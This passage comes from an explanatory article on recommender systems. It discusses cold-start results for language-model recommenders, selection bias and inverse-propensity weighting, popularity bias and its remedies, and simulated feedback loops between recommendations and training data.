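| GPT-3.5 | 0.049 | 0.292 | 0.112 |
| GPT-4 | 0.054 | 0.279 | 0.141 |

The evidence for GPT-4's lead over the random walk in films is weak. The precision scores are all multiples of one in 130, which implies that the test covered just 13 people with ten recommendations each. GPT-4 found five of their hidden films and the random walk found three. By the same reasoning, the music test covered about 38 people. Di Palma and colleagues also warn that, according to earlier research, GPT-4 had memorised about 81% of a widely used MovieLens dataset. The book test was larger, and GPT-4's advantage over the random walk in that test was statistically significant.

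Zhang and colleagues similarly found that OneRec, which builds on a language model, had 14 to 44% higher recall than SASRec on the three datasets for users with one to ten past choices. For established users, its lead was only 1 to 20%. Language models therefore seem to help most when a person's history is short, though a few recorded choices are still necessary.

New items are often missed at retrieval, before ranking begins. Dong and colleagues used the usual design, in which a fast method retrieves 200 candidates and a language model reorders them. The best single retrieval method on each dataset included the right item in only 4.6 to 22.9% of cases. Even when the researchers added the right item to the candidates by hand, a 32-billion-parameter language model beat the best conventional method only on news, where most articles are new and the text is informative. In the full process, the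 right item reached the top ten at most 1.4% of the time.

Combining ten retrieval methods, with weights learned from past choices, raised the share of right items among the candidates on all five datasets, from 4.6% to 7.5% for news. A small conventional ranker then improved the top ten on every dataset, while the language model made it worse on two and no better on the other three. For restaurants, favouring new items during retrieval raised the share of chosen new restaurants that were retrieved by about 10 percentage points, but lowered the share for familiar ones by 4 to 5 points.

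The language models in these tests worked from instructions alone, and training them on a service's own data could change the results. Netflix trains GenRec on its own records and can include fuller descriptions of new releases in the text the model reads, but Li and colleagues at Netflix don't report separate results for new titles or new members.

Language models are also slow. On the same graphics processor, a graph network scored about 55,000 pairs of users and items per second, and a language model with 8 billion parameters scored about 59. Reordering 200 candidates for one visitor would take the graph network 4 milliseconds and the language model more than 3 seconds. Dong and colleagues therefore suggest using language models in advance, for example to turn descriptions into numbers for the retrieval stage. Tubi already does this with its scripts and summaries, and it needs to process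 a title only when it arrives or its description changes.

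## Uneven data: who rates what, and which items are popular

The cold-start problem eases as a service collects more data, but two other distortions remain. People choose what they watch and rate, so the filled cells of the rating matrix are not a fair sample of everyone's opinions. A small share of the items also attracts most of the activity, and many methods give those items an even larger share of the recommendations. Both distortions are present when a service first trains a model, and retraining on the resulting data can make them worse.

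### Selection bias

Suppose 50 of 100 viewers would give a horror film 5 stars and the other 50 would give it 1, so its true average is 3. If 80% of the first group and 10% of the second rate the film, the service receives forty 5s and five 1s, which average 4.56. This distortion is called *selection bias*. A larger audience doesn't reduce it, because the same proportions give the same wrong average.

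An ordinary offline test can't detect the problem, because the ratings held out for testing are skewed in the same way. A model that predicts 4.56 for everybody has an RMSE of 1.26 on the 45 ratings the service has, but 2.53 on all 100 viewers.

To measure selection bias, researchers need people's opinions of items they didn't choose. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a 2006 survey of users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's online radio service, in which each person rated ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000. For 5,400 of them, the researchers compared these ratings with the ones they had already given to songs on the list during normal listening. Ratings of 4 and 5 were far rarer for the random songs. In about 1,700 cases someone had rated the same song both ways, and the two ratings mostly agreed, so the gap came from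 which songs people had rated rather than from a change of mind.

Almost 65% of the listeners said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. But they thought they rated songs they hated nearly as readily as songs they loved: 78% said they did so "very often" for hated songs, against 94% for loved ones. The records of 400 listeners give a very different picture:

| Listener's opinion of the song | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
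|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the service had a rating | 1.4% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 22.5% |

Listeners were 16 times as likely to have rated a song they loved as one they hated. The survey asked what people did when they heard a song, but LaunchCast let listeners steer their stations towards music they liked, so they probably seldom heard songs they hated. If so, much of the bias came from *exposure*, meaning which items a user had a chance to respond to.

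Marlin and colleagues then trained a model that sorts listeners into types. When it learned from the chosen ratings alone, its predictions for the random songs were off by 1.21 stars on average. Building the chances in the table into the model cut the error to 0.71. Ten random-song ratings from each of the 400 listeners were enough to estimate those chances. A model that adjusted the chances itself while learning from the chosen ratings did much worse, because it treated almost all the missing ratings as 2s.

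### Inverse-propensity weighting

*Inverse-propensity weighting* corrects selection bias by dividing each rating by the chance that the service would observe it, called its *propensity*:

estimated average = (1 / number of viewers) × Σ (rating / propensity)

For the horror film, this gives (40 × 5/0.8 + 5 × 1/0.1)/100 = (250 + 50)/100, or exactly 3. Each 1-star rating now counts ten times, because only one in ten people who disliked the film rated it.

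Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) brought this method from medical statistics to recommendation in *Recommendations as Treatments*. In matrix factorisation, the program divides each squared error by the rating's propensity and otherwise trains as usual. Dividing by propensity can also correct a finished model's score. To show this, the researchers artificially filled in the missing ratings in a MovieLens table, so that they knew every "true" rating, and then hid about 95% of them, mostly low ones. They invented one model that predicted 5 stars for many films with a true rating of 1, and another that predicted 5 stars for the same number of films with a true rating of 4.

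| Average error in stars | True | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that mistakes 1s for 5s | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Model that mistakes 4s for 5s | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The unweighted estimate picks the wrong model because the data includes few of the films with a true rating of 1, which would have revealed that model's mistakes.

On Yahoo's random songs, weighting cut the average error of matrix factorisation from 1.15 to 0.81 stars. Schnabel and colleagues also asked 290 paid online workers to pick a coat from a simulated shop with 300 coats, then to rate 24 they had looked at and 16 drawn at random. Weighting cut the error on the random coats only from 0.92 to 0.86.

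The method's main weakness is that a service rarely knows the propensities. If it assumed that 20% of the people who disliked the horror film had rated it, when the true figure is 10%, the estimated average would be 2.75. A service can estimate propensities by asking a few people to rate random items, as with the Yahoo songs. It can also predict them from recorded facts, such as a shopper's age and whether the shop promoted the coat. This needs no random items, but it misses causes that nobody recorded, such as a friend's advice. In simulations, Schnabel and colleagues found that even poor estimates never did worse than using no weights. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) addresses the fact that the chance of a rating can depend on both the item and the opinion, so correcting for only one is incomplete.

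Weighting cannot help if the chance of a rating is zero. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) point out in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* that a service breaks the requirement that this chance be above zero just by never recommending the same item to a person twice.

The method also has high variance, meaning that its results depend heavily on a few ratings. With the LaunchCast figures, a 2-star rating would count as 91 ratings and a 5-star rating as 4.4, so one accidental 2-star rating could outweigh twenty deliberate 5-star ratings. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) limits this by capping the weights. If a service treated every propensity below 5% as 5%, no rating could count as more than 20. Capping brings back some selection bias, but Schnabel and colleagues' error bounds suggest that the trade-off is often worthwhile.

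### Why the methods favour popular items

A model has *popularity bias* if it recommends popular items more often than users' tastes warrant. *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Douban, a Chinese review site. The most popular 20% of items received 86.3% of the activity, but matrix factorisation gave them more than 99.7% of the places in its recommendations. The most popular 0.6% received more than 63% of the places.

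**Shrinkage.** Regularisation pulls the learned numbers of items with few ratings towards zero, much as the corrected averages keep a new film's score down. A film with only two ratings, both 5 stars, therefore gets a lower prediction than a film with 200 ratings, all 5 stars.

With many factors, the penalty mostly affects the length of a film's vector, while the vector's direction represents the kind of film it is. The dot product grows with length, so a popular film outranks an obscure one whose vector points in the same direction.

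Suppose 1,000 people watched *Alien*, 1,000 watched *Blade Runner* and 500 watched both. Four people watched a third film, and all four had also watched *Alien*. If a program scores films by the share of *Alien*'s viewers who also watched them, *Blade Runner* scores 0.5 and the third film 0.004. Amazon's cosine formula, which adjusts for the size of each audience, leaves *Blade Runner* at 0.5 and raises the third film only to 0.06. The third film can't score well until more people have watched it.

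**Too few factors.** Lin and colleagues offer a more general explanation, based on singular value decomposition. This technique splits a table of scores into patterns, starting with the one that accounts for most of the table. Each pattern gives every user one number and every item one number, and multiplies them. Suppose three people have all watched *Alien*, the first two have also watched *Blade Runner*, and the third has watched *Casablanca*. These are the third person's scores:

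| | *Alien* | *Blade Runner* | *Casablanca* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of viewers | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Third person's record | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Scores from the first pattern | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Scores from the first two patterns | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first pattern ranks the films by popularity for everybody, so it places *Blade Runner* above *Casablanca* even for the third person, who has watched *Casablanca* but not *Blade Runner*. Her own taste affects the ranking only when the second pattern is added.

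Lin and colleagues found the same in three types of model on three real datasets. The items' numbers in the first pattern had a cosine similarity of more than 0.98 with the items' popularity. They also proved that the match becomes nearly perfect as popularity becomes more concentrated. A model with fewer factors can represent fewer patterns, so the first one has more influence. On MovieLens data, reducing the number of factors did shift the recommendations towards popular films.

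Training by gradient descent has a similar effect. The first pattern grows quickly and the others slowly, so popularity bias is worst at the start and declines as training continues. Stopping early, a common way to limit overfitting, therefore tends to leave more of this bias.

### Who loses

Popularity bias most obviously hurts people with unusual tastes. In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues (2019) studied a million MovieLens ratings from 6,040 people and counted the top 20% of films as popular. They defined niche viewers as the fifth of users with the smallest share of popular films in their records, and less popular films made up more than half of those records. Blockbuster viewers were the fifth with the largest share, which averaged over 85%.

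The researchers tuned two neighbourhood methods and two factor models to similar accuracy. All four recommended almost only popular films, to every group. To measure the mismatch, they used the relative change in popularity:

mismatch = (average popularity of recommendations − average popularity of the person's record) / average popularity of the person's record

If on average 10% of users had rated each film in Ana's record and 30% had rated each film recommended to her, her mismatch would be 2. Niche viewers had the largest mismatch with every method. SVD++, which also learns from which films people chose to rate, came closest to people's records. In *Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, a 2020 study of film and music data, the item-based method took almost 100% of its recommendations from the most popular group, even for the people with the most unusual records.

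Someone may like recommendations despite a mismatch in popularity. Kowald, Schedl and Lex (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation*, therefore also measured accuracy when they repeated the study with 3,000 listeners and 352,805 artists from Last.fm. They predicted how much each person would listen to an artist, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The table gives the average error.

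| Listeners | Similar users | Non-negative matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Least mainstream | 49.8 | 38.5 |
| In the middle | 42.5 | 30.6 |
| Most mainstream | 46.0 | 37.3 |

The least mainstream listeners had the largest errors with all four personalised methods tested, but the gap between them and the most mainstream listeners was modest. It was 3% for non-negative factorisation, which allows no negative factors. The middle group had the smallest errors, probably because its members had listened to more artists. Unlike in the film data, the popularity mismatch did not differ clearly between the groups. Kowald and colleagues suggest this is because the music catalogue is much larger.

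Results in later studies also vary with the method and the kind of item. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022) reports that readers with niche or varied tastes had large records but got worse recommendations than readers of bestsellers. Non-negative factorisation, however, treated the groups equally. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) summarises a study of music recommendation in which every personalised method except SLIM, the linear method that preceded EASE, increased popularity bias for women.

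The most recent evidence goes against the usual account. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Music, tested a transformer on four datasets in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026). On three of them, including one of a million MovieLens ratings, it recommended items that were on average less popular than those in people's histories. On the fourth, which records visits to places in Tokyo, the popularity of its recommendations already matched people's histories well. Popularity bias is therefore not a fixed property of collaborative filtering, so a service has to measure it in its own system.

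The makers of little-known items also lose out. On Douban, the less popular 80% of items received 13.7% of the activity but less than 0.3% of the recommendations. Schirmer and colleagues point out that streaming services usually pay artists according to how much people listen, so fewer recommendations mean less income. They add that this can deepen existing inequalities, such as the under-representation of women among recorded artists.

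### Popularity as a sign of quality

*The Impact of Popularity Bias on Fairness and Calibration in Recommendation* (2019) accepts that popular items are popular for a reason, but objects to algorithms exaggerating their lead. Lin and colleagues also aim to stop the exaggeration without removing popularity altogether. When they increased the penalty on the first pattern, accuracy rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to losing useful information that popularity carries.

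Ordinary offline tests can't show how much of a film's popularity comes from its appeal, because people can only choose films they have come across. The direct way to find out is to compare how people respond to films the service has displayed to them. Suppose a service displayed film X 100,000 times and 9,000 people watched it, and displayed film Y 2,000 times and 300 people watched it. X has 30 times the audience, but 15% of Y's displays led to a viewing, compared with 9% of X's. This comparison is still unfair if the service displayed Y only to likely fans, so the service needs to display both films to randomly chosen people or weight the results to account for how likely each display was.

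Lin and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the Yahoo songs and the coats, training models on people's own choices and testing them on the randomly assigned items. Penalising the first pattern improved the ranking score of matrix factorisation by 1.8% for songs and 5.8% for coats. In another test they sampled the hidden choices so that popular and obscure items appeared equally often, and the score on Douban rose by 60%. That test removes any advantage popular items have from being better liked, so it probably exaggerates the benefit. The random-item test shows little about songs that hardly anyone has heard, because every song on Yahoo's list already had at least 500 ratings.

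### Remedies and their cost in accuracy

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts. A common shortcut is to treat an item's popularity as its propensity and divide each example's weight by, say, the square root of the item's number of viewers. An example from a film with 10,000 viewers then counts a tenth as much as one from a film with 100.

Liu, Weis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* that the weights should also depend on the user. In three datasets (check-ins, business reviews and book reviews), active users who liked little-known items were about a quarter of all users but supplied 38 to 45% of the interactions. Adding more of these users to the training data improved recommendations for users in general more than adding users from any other group. Their method, PAIR, therefore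 gives extra weight to little-known items and adjusts how much active users count.

They compared it with weighting by item popularity alone and with two other remedies. One adds a penalty during training when popular items get higher scores, and the other re-ranks the finished list by adding points to less popular items. The table shows the results on Amazon book reviews for matrix factorisation and LightGCN, a graph neural network. Recall is measured on the top 20 recommendations, and coverage is the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one person's top 20.

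| | Factorisation: recall | Factorisation: coverage | LightGCN: recall | LightGCN: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.39% | 46.2% | 3.49% | 24.3% |
| Weights for items | 0.40% | 49.6% | 3.51% | 24.8% |
| Weights for items and users (PAIR) | 0.43% | 51.8% | 3.52% | 25.5% |
| Training penalty | 0.17% | 70.2% | 3.44% | 25.6% |
| Re-ranking | 0.20% | 92.4% | 3.51% | 30.2% |

Re-ranking doubled the coverage of matrix factorisation but halved its recall. With LightGCN, it raised coverage without lowering recall. Liu and colleagues report that re-ranking lowers recall by about 10% on average over the three datasets and two models. Most of that average drop comes from the single case in which matrix factorisation lost half its recall.

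PAIR raised recall by an average of 20% for matrix factorisation but only 1.2% for LightGCN. The larger figure is somewhat suspect because the matrix factorisation baseline was probably poor. It found only a ninth as many of the right books as LightGCN, whereas well-tuned simple models usually come much closer. On the check-in data, tuning PAIR also produced the same weights as the item-only method, so considering users' activity added nothing.

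A narrower penalty can do less damage. Lin and colleagues penalise only the first pattern. In ordinary tests, this improved the accuracy of matrix factorisation by 4 to 14% on four datasets and lowered it by 1.6% on the fifth, from the news site Globo. The penalty added almost nothing to the training time.

All of these remedies push every user's list in the same direction, which is wrong for someone who likes blockbusters. Schirmer and colleagues instead compare each person's recommendations with their history. If 80% of the items in Ana's history are less popular than the item of median popularity in her recommendations, her list is too mainstream, because the figure would be 50% if the two matched. Their method, SPREE, estimates the direction in the transformer's internal numbers that separates histories of popular items from histories of obscure ones. When the transformer makes recommendations,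 SPREE shifts Ana's numbers along that direction by an amount that depends on her predicted mismatch, without retraining. Where the recommended items were already less popular than those in people's histories, SPREE corrected the error, while two methods that always favour little-known items made it worse.

Shen's extension of EASE adds evidence about the items themselves, which none of these methods do. Ordinary regularisation pulls an item's weights towards zero, but Shen's also pulls them towards weights based on facts the items share, such as a common author. At one setting, the pull is more than three times as strong on an item with 5 interactions as on one with 5,000.

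Shen defined little-known items as the half of the catalogue with the fewest interactions. On Amazon's book data, the share of people's little-known choices that appeared in their top 20 recommendations rose from 2.5% with plain EASE to 5.5%, and overall accuracy rose by 4%. Plain EASE ran out of memory on Last.fm data, so the comparison there used a smaller version of EASE, and the share rose from 4.1% to 9.6%. Adding the same facts to the finished scores, as a re-ranking method would, raised the share to only 7.4%.

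The gains were much smaller for local businesses on Yelp, where the data contained fewer facts relative to the size of the catalogue. Shen's model found 0.7% of the little-known businesses people chose. Weighted matrix factorisation found almost none, but its overall accuracy was 7% higher than that of Shen's model. The old item-based method found the most, 2.4%, but its overall accuracy was 31% lower than that of weighted factorisation.

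## Feedback loops between recommendations and training data

A recommender shapes the records it later learns from, because people mostly respond to what it shows them. Resnick and colleagues recognised this danger in 1994, when GroupLens had only a handful of users. If the first readers rate an article too highly, other people open it and correct the score. If the first ratings are too low, "others who would have rated it highly may never look at it", and the score stays too low. The researchers suggested rewarding people who read and rated such articles with money, fame or access to other people's ratings. They also expected readers to form small groups with shared interests, and wondered whether these groups would close themselves off. They thought this might not happen, because many groups would break up quickly and many readers would belong to several at once and carry good articles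 between them.

### How the loop works

The cycle has four steps:

1. The service shows each visitor the items that its model ranks highest.
2. The visitor chooses among them.
3. The service records the choice.
4. The service retrains the model on the enlarged record and goes back to step 1.

Suppose two films are equally good, but by chance one has 6 plays and the other has 4. The service shows the leader to 90% of the next 1,000 visitors and the other film to the rest. Half of the people shown each film play it.

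| | Leader | Other film |
|---|---|---|
| Plays at the start | 6 | 4 |
| Showings | 900 | 100 |
| New plays | 450 | 50 |
| Total plays | 456 | 54 |
| New plays per showing | 50% | 50% |

Suppose one film has 6 plays and another has 4, and a recommender shows the leader to 900 of the next 1,000 visitors and the other film to the remaining 100. If half the people shown each film play it, the totals become 456 and 54. The leader's share of all plays has risen from 60% to 89%, and a model that counts plays will treat this as strong evidence that people prefer it. After another 1,000 visitors the totals would be 906 and 104, a ratio approaching the nine to one at which the films were shown. Quality hardly matters, because even if 60% of the people shown the other film had played it, it would have only 64 plays after the first round.

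People can add to the imbalance independently of the software. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes how users who tend to copy the majority make the data more lopsided, which makes the majority's choices more prominent and easier to copy.

### Narrowing towards a person's main interest

The loop can also narrow what one person sees. Steck (2018), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, considered a viewer who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, and asked which ten recommendations would best predict her later choices. If each romance on the list has a 70% chance of being a hit and each action film a 30% chance, ten romances yield 10 × 0.7 = 7.0 expected hits, while seven romances and three action films yield 7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3 = 5.8. A ranker that maximises hits therefore recommends no action films, although they make up 30% of her viewing. If she then watches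 20 films from such lists, romance rises from 70% to 75% of her record, and the next model is even less likely to recommend an action film.

A list is *calibrated* if it reflects a person's various interests in the right proportions. Steck, who later proposed EASE, warned that the usual offline tests can easily push a system away from this. One remedy is to re-rank the finished recommendations, for which Kaya and Bridge (2019), in *A Comparison of Calibrated and Intent-Aware Recommendations*, give this formula:

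score = (1 − λ) × relevance + λ × calibration

The program builds the list one film at a time, always adding the film with the highest score. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much calibration counts. For the romance viewer, suppose relevance is 0.7 for a romance and 0.3 for an action film, and calibration is minus the gap between the list's share of romances and 70%. The program still picks ten romances when λ is 0.5, but picks seven romances and three action films when λ is 0.9. A moderate setting may therefore have no effect, so a service has to check the lists it produces.

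The calibrated list has 1.2 fewer expected hits, so it will score worse in an offline test. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey that shares its title with Steck's paper, groups the method with other efforts to look beyond accuracy, since accurate lists can be boring. Calibration is limited because it copies the mix of genres in the person's record. If years of romance-heavy lists have already pushed that record to 90% romance, the calibrated list will be 90% romance too.

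### Models of a whole market

A company can't observe the same customers over the same period both with and without its recommender, and outside researchers rarely get access to its data. Most studies of the feedback loop therefore use mathematical models or simulated customers.

*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) begins with a market of two products. Customers arrive one at a time and buy one product each. Without recommendations, 70% of them would choose product W. The recommender always suggests whichever product has sold more, and half of the customers accept the suggestion. The probability that the next customer buys W is therefore 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.85 when W is ahead and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 when it is behind.

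The market therefore settles with W taking either 85% or 35% of sales. Fleder and Hosanagar calculated that W ends up at 85% in about 73% of cases. In the other 27%, a few early sales of the rival are enough to keep W permanently behind, even though most people prefer it. On average, W's final share is about 30 percentage points from an even split, compared with 20 points without recommendations. Recommendations can also make sales more even. If 60% of customers prefer W and a quarter of them accept suggestions, W ends up with either 70% or 45%, and 45% is closer to an even split than the original 60%.

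They then simulated 50 customers and 50 products as points on a map, with each customer preferring products nearby. At the start, customers knew most of the mainstream products and a few near their own tastes. A recommendation made a product permanently known to the customer and briefly more prominent. They measured concentration with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if all products sell equally and close to 1 if a few products take nearly all sales.

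Common collaborative filters could make sales more concentrated even when they gave popular products less weight, as many companies' filters do. Individual diversity could rise at the same time. Suppose four people each play a different favourite song ten times, and a recommender then leads each of them to switch half of those plays to the same new hit. Each person now hears two songs instead of one, but the hit gets half of all plays, whereas each favourite had a quarter before. Fleder and Hosanagar add that a recommender can spread sales more evenly when it replaces a best-seller list, which favours popular products more strongly.

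*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) examines popularity bias under repeated recommendation. Mansoury's thesis, *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021), describes 20 rounds of the loop on a million MovieLens ratings, using a user-based method, Bayesian personalised ranking and a popularity list. The average popularity of the recommended films rose from round to round, fastest with Bayesian personalised ranking. As recommendations concentrate on popular films, they cover less of the catalogue. Mansoury warns that the recorded tastes of a minority may also drift towards those of the majority, until the system can no longer tell the groups apart.

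### Retraining and similar behaviour

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) studied the added effect of repeated retraining. They simulated 100 people with fixed tastes. In each round, ten new items entered the catalogue and each person chose one new item. Four recommenders used popularity, item descriptions, friends' choices and matrix factorisation, respectively. For comparison, a fifth recommended items at random, and a sixth used exact data on how much each person would enjoy every item.

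The researchers measured how alike two people had become with the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of items both had chosen divided by the number that at least one had chosen. If Ana and Ben have each watched five films and share two, their index is 2/8, or 0.25. People with the same tastes should end up with many of the same items, so the researchers counted only the similarity beyond what the all-knowing recommender produced.

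Training each recommender once, after 50 rounds, made people's choices slightly too similar, but similarity then returned to the ideal level. With retraining after every round, the excess similarity kept growing under every method except random recommendation, and people did not enjoy their choices more. The people who lost the most enjoyment were generally those whose choices had moved closest to someone else's. Matrix factorisation and description-based filtering made people's choices about equally similar, but matrix factorisation concentrated consumption on fewer items, so a service that tracks only one of these effects can miss the other.

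### When tastes change too

What people see may also change their tastes. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a user who was shown five of 100 items in each of 5,000 rounds. The chance of a click depended on the user's current interest in the item. Each click then shifted that interest slightly, and ignoring the item shifted it the opposite way. For about half of the items, a click lowered interest, as happens when people tire of something.

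"Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems", a 2019 paper from DeepMind, compared how fast different recommenders drove a user's interests away from their starting point. The fastest had advance information about which items would grow on the user most quickly. The next fastest had perfect information about the user's current interests. Two bandit algorithms, which had to learn those interests from clicks, were slower, and random recommendations were slowest by a wide margin. All except the random one soon showed the user only the same five items. Greater accuracy thus made the problem worse. But interests drifted even under random recommendations, so in this model a recommender with a fixed catalogue can change the speed of the drift but cannot prevent it.

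Adding a little randomness to the perfectly informed recommender sped up the drift, because random recommendations uncovered items that the user came to like even faster, while larger amounts slowed it. Adding new items helped more. When five new items arrived every round, the drift stopped for the random recommender and both bandit algorithms, since no item had to be shown repeatedly. It continued for the two recommenders with perfect information, which kept recommending the same top-ranked items.

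### Does individual diversity rise or fall?

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, tried to simulate the feedback loop more realistically. They started from the purchase histories of 2,191 American Amazon customers, with products grouped into 1,561 categories such as vitamins. They simulated 24 months of shopping, using the customers' real shopping days and basket sizes, and retrained the recommender every month. An *adoption rate* set the share of purchases that customers took from the recommender's list of 20 rather than choosing on their own.

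The researchers compared the market after 24 months at different adoption rates. The table shows the difference between no adoption and full adoption for two of the seven recommenders, NeuMF (a neural version of matrix factorisation) and LightGCN (a graph network). A lower Gini coefficient for individuals means people spread their purchases more evenly.

| | NeuMF | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Gini coefficient | down 35% | down 11% |
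| Gini coefficient for all sales | almost unchanged | up 28% |
| Similarity between customers | down 33% | up 110% |

Individual diversity rose with adoption for every recommender. Collective diversity fell for all of them except NeuMF, which was also the most accurate. LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories, which explains why its customers became so alike. The gain in individual diversity came almost entirely from medium and heavy buyers. It hardly changed for the lightest tenth of customers, probably because the models had too little data on them.

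A few months later, the same group reached a different conclusion about individuals. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with eight recommenders, using Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records. Comparing end states again suggested that heavier use of recommendations usually makes individuals' consumption more diverse. But when they fixed the adoption rate and followed individuals month by month, each person's diversity fell throughout, in both datasets and with every recommender. They concluded that the earlier gain appeared only because they had looked just at the end states.

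That conclusion goes too far, because the two comparisons answer different questions. To find out what recommendations do, we have to compare people who use them with people who don't at the same date, and in most cases the users had more even consumption. The simulated customers' consumption became less even over time at every adoption rate tested, including zero, so the recommender can't be the sole cause.

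The measure also exaggerates the narrowing, because it reflects how evenly a person's purchases are spread across the products they have bought, not how many products there are. If Ana has bought four products once each, her Gini coefficient is 0. If she then buys one of them four more times and also tries a fifth product, the coefficient rises to 0.36, which counts as a fall in diversity even though she has bought something new. Over 24 months, anyone who regularly buys a few staples will show the same pattern.

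The effect on the market as a whole depends heavily on the kind of goods. On Amazon data, one graph-based recommender raised the Gini coefficient for all sales from 0.71 without adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. On Last.fm the effect was mild. The most popular music gained plays from its existing listeners but almost no new listeners, and the item-based neighbourhood method increased both individual and collective diversity. In both datasets, concentration grew more slowly as the months passed, so the market seemed to be approaching a limit.

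### How much depends on the simulated person

Each of these results depends on an assumption about how people behave, and a modest change in that assumption can change the outcome. In the two-product model, W can end up permanently behind only if customers accept more than about 29% of recommendations. At an acceptance rate of 10%, W always ends up ahead, with 73% of sales instead of 70%. A shop would need to know its own acceptance rate to judge whether accidental hits are a concern.

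The simulated users in Chaney and colleagues' study know on average 98% of an item's value to them before they choose it, so they can learn almost nothing from a recommender. It still influences them strongly, because they multiply each item's appeal by a factor that shrinks further down the list. They choose the item in tenth place over the one in first only if it is more than six times as appealing. With such users, recommendations can do harm more easily than good. The researchers report that other position factors gave the same results, but they don't report a test with users who know less.

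Models of changing tastes depend heavily on whether they assume that exposure increases or reduces interest. The simplest model in Jiang and colleagues' paper multiplies a person's interest in an item by a constant each time the item appears. If the constant is 1.1, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten showings and keeps growing without limit. If it is 0.9, the interest shrinks to 0.35 and keeps falling toward zero. The researchers chose to study the case in which interest grows without limit. They acknowledge that a service can't observe interests directly, so it would need a good substitute measure to find out which case applies to its users.

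In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulations, customers who ignore the recommender choose from a set made up of 40% popular items, 40% items they have bought before and 20% items they have never tried. They therefore choose familiar items most of the time, which may explain much of the narrowing that occurs when no one uses the recommender. The rule also leaves out price and brand loyalty, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

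### Evidence that the loop can reduce similarity

Krauth and colleagues isolated the effect of the feedback loop by training the same model on two kinds of data. One version learned from people's responses to its own recommendations. The other learned from ratings of randomly chosen items, although it too recommended whatever it ranked highest. Any difference between them comes from the loop. Chaney and colleagues instead compared a recommender with an ideal one, which doesn't isolate the loop, because matrix factorisation might make people's behaviour too similar whatever data it learns from.

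They expected the loop to increase similarity, and gave an example. One person likes drama and horror, and another likes drama and science fiction. If the system happens to offer both of them a drama first, both rate it highly, so it offers more drama and never collects the ratings that would show their tastes differ. Offering both one random science-fiction film would reveal the difference.

In simulations with tastes estimated from 100,000 MovieLens ratings, the feedback loop made people's recommendations more alike. But in an environment based on Chaney and colleagues' own, the version that learned from random data produced more similar recommendations than the one in the loop. The excess similarity there therefore had another cause, perhaps the model itself or the amount of data. This is consistent with the earlier finding that people became too similar under repeated retraining, but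 it means that breaking the loop would not have solved the problem. In both environments, the version that learned from random data generally predicted and ranked more accurately than the one in the loop.

### Detecting a loop

In the example of the two films, the loop is visible in plays per showing but not in total plays. A service can calculate plays per showing only if it keeps an *exposure log*, a record of every item it displayed, including those people ignored. The log should also include each item's position, the model version and the probability with which the system chose the item. Chaney and colleagues recommend that companies at least store information about the recommender alongside people's behaviour, so that analysts can later separate its influence from people's own tastes. One warning sign is an item whose share of plays keeps moving towards its share of showings while its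 plays per showing stay level with its rivals'.

Plays per showing still overstate the appeal of a film that the system shows mainly to its likely fans, but a *randomly served holdout* avoids this. On a small share of visits, the service fills one slot on the screen with a random item and stores the responses separately. It can then train one model on the holdout and another on an equal amount of ordinary data, and test both on further random showings. If the model trained on ordinary data does worse, the feedback loop or users' own selectivity has distorted that data.

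The holdout has to be large enough for the catalogue. With a million visits a day, a 1% holdout gives 10,000 random showings a day. In a catalogue of 100 items, each item gets 100 of these, enough to measure a play rate of 50% to within about 10 percentage points, but in a catalogue of 10,000 items each gets only one, and the service can only draw conclusions about groups of items.

The feedback loop also distorts comparisons between recommenders. Resnick and colleagues pointed out that ratings collected while people follow recommender X are a biased sample for judging recommender Y, since Y might have led them to other articles they would have liked. Their solution was to ask everyone in their next trial to rate the same full set of articles. Chaney and colleagues make a similar point about the MovieLens data, which many of the field's comparisons rely on. MovieLens chose its recommendations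 by collaborative filtering, so offline tests on its ratings probably favour collaborative filtering.

### Remedies in simulation

Because the system decides what to show, it can record the probability of showing each item, but it can't record people's private reasons for rating something. Inverse-propensity weighting is therefore more practical against the feedback loop than against ordinary selection bias. In the two-film example, the weights are 1/0.9 for the leader and 1/0.1 for the other film, so the 450 new plays and the 50 new plays both become 500, which removes the false lead.

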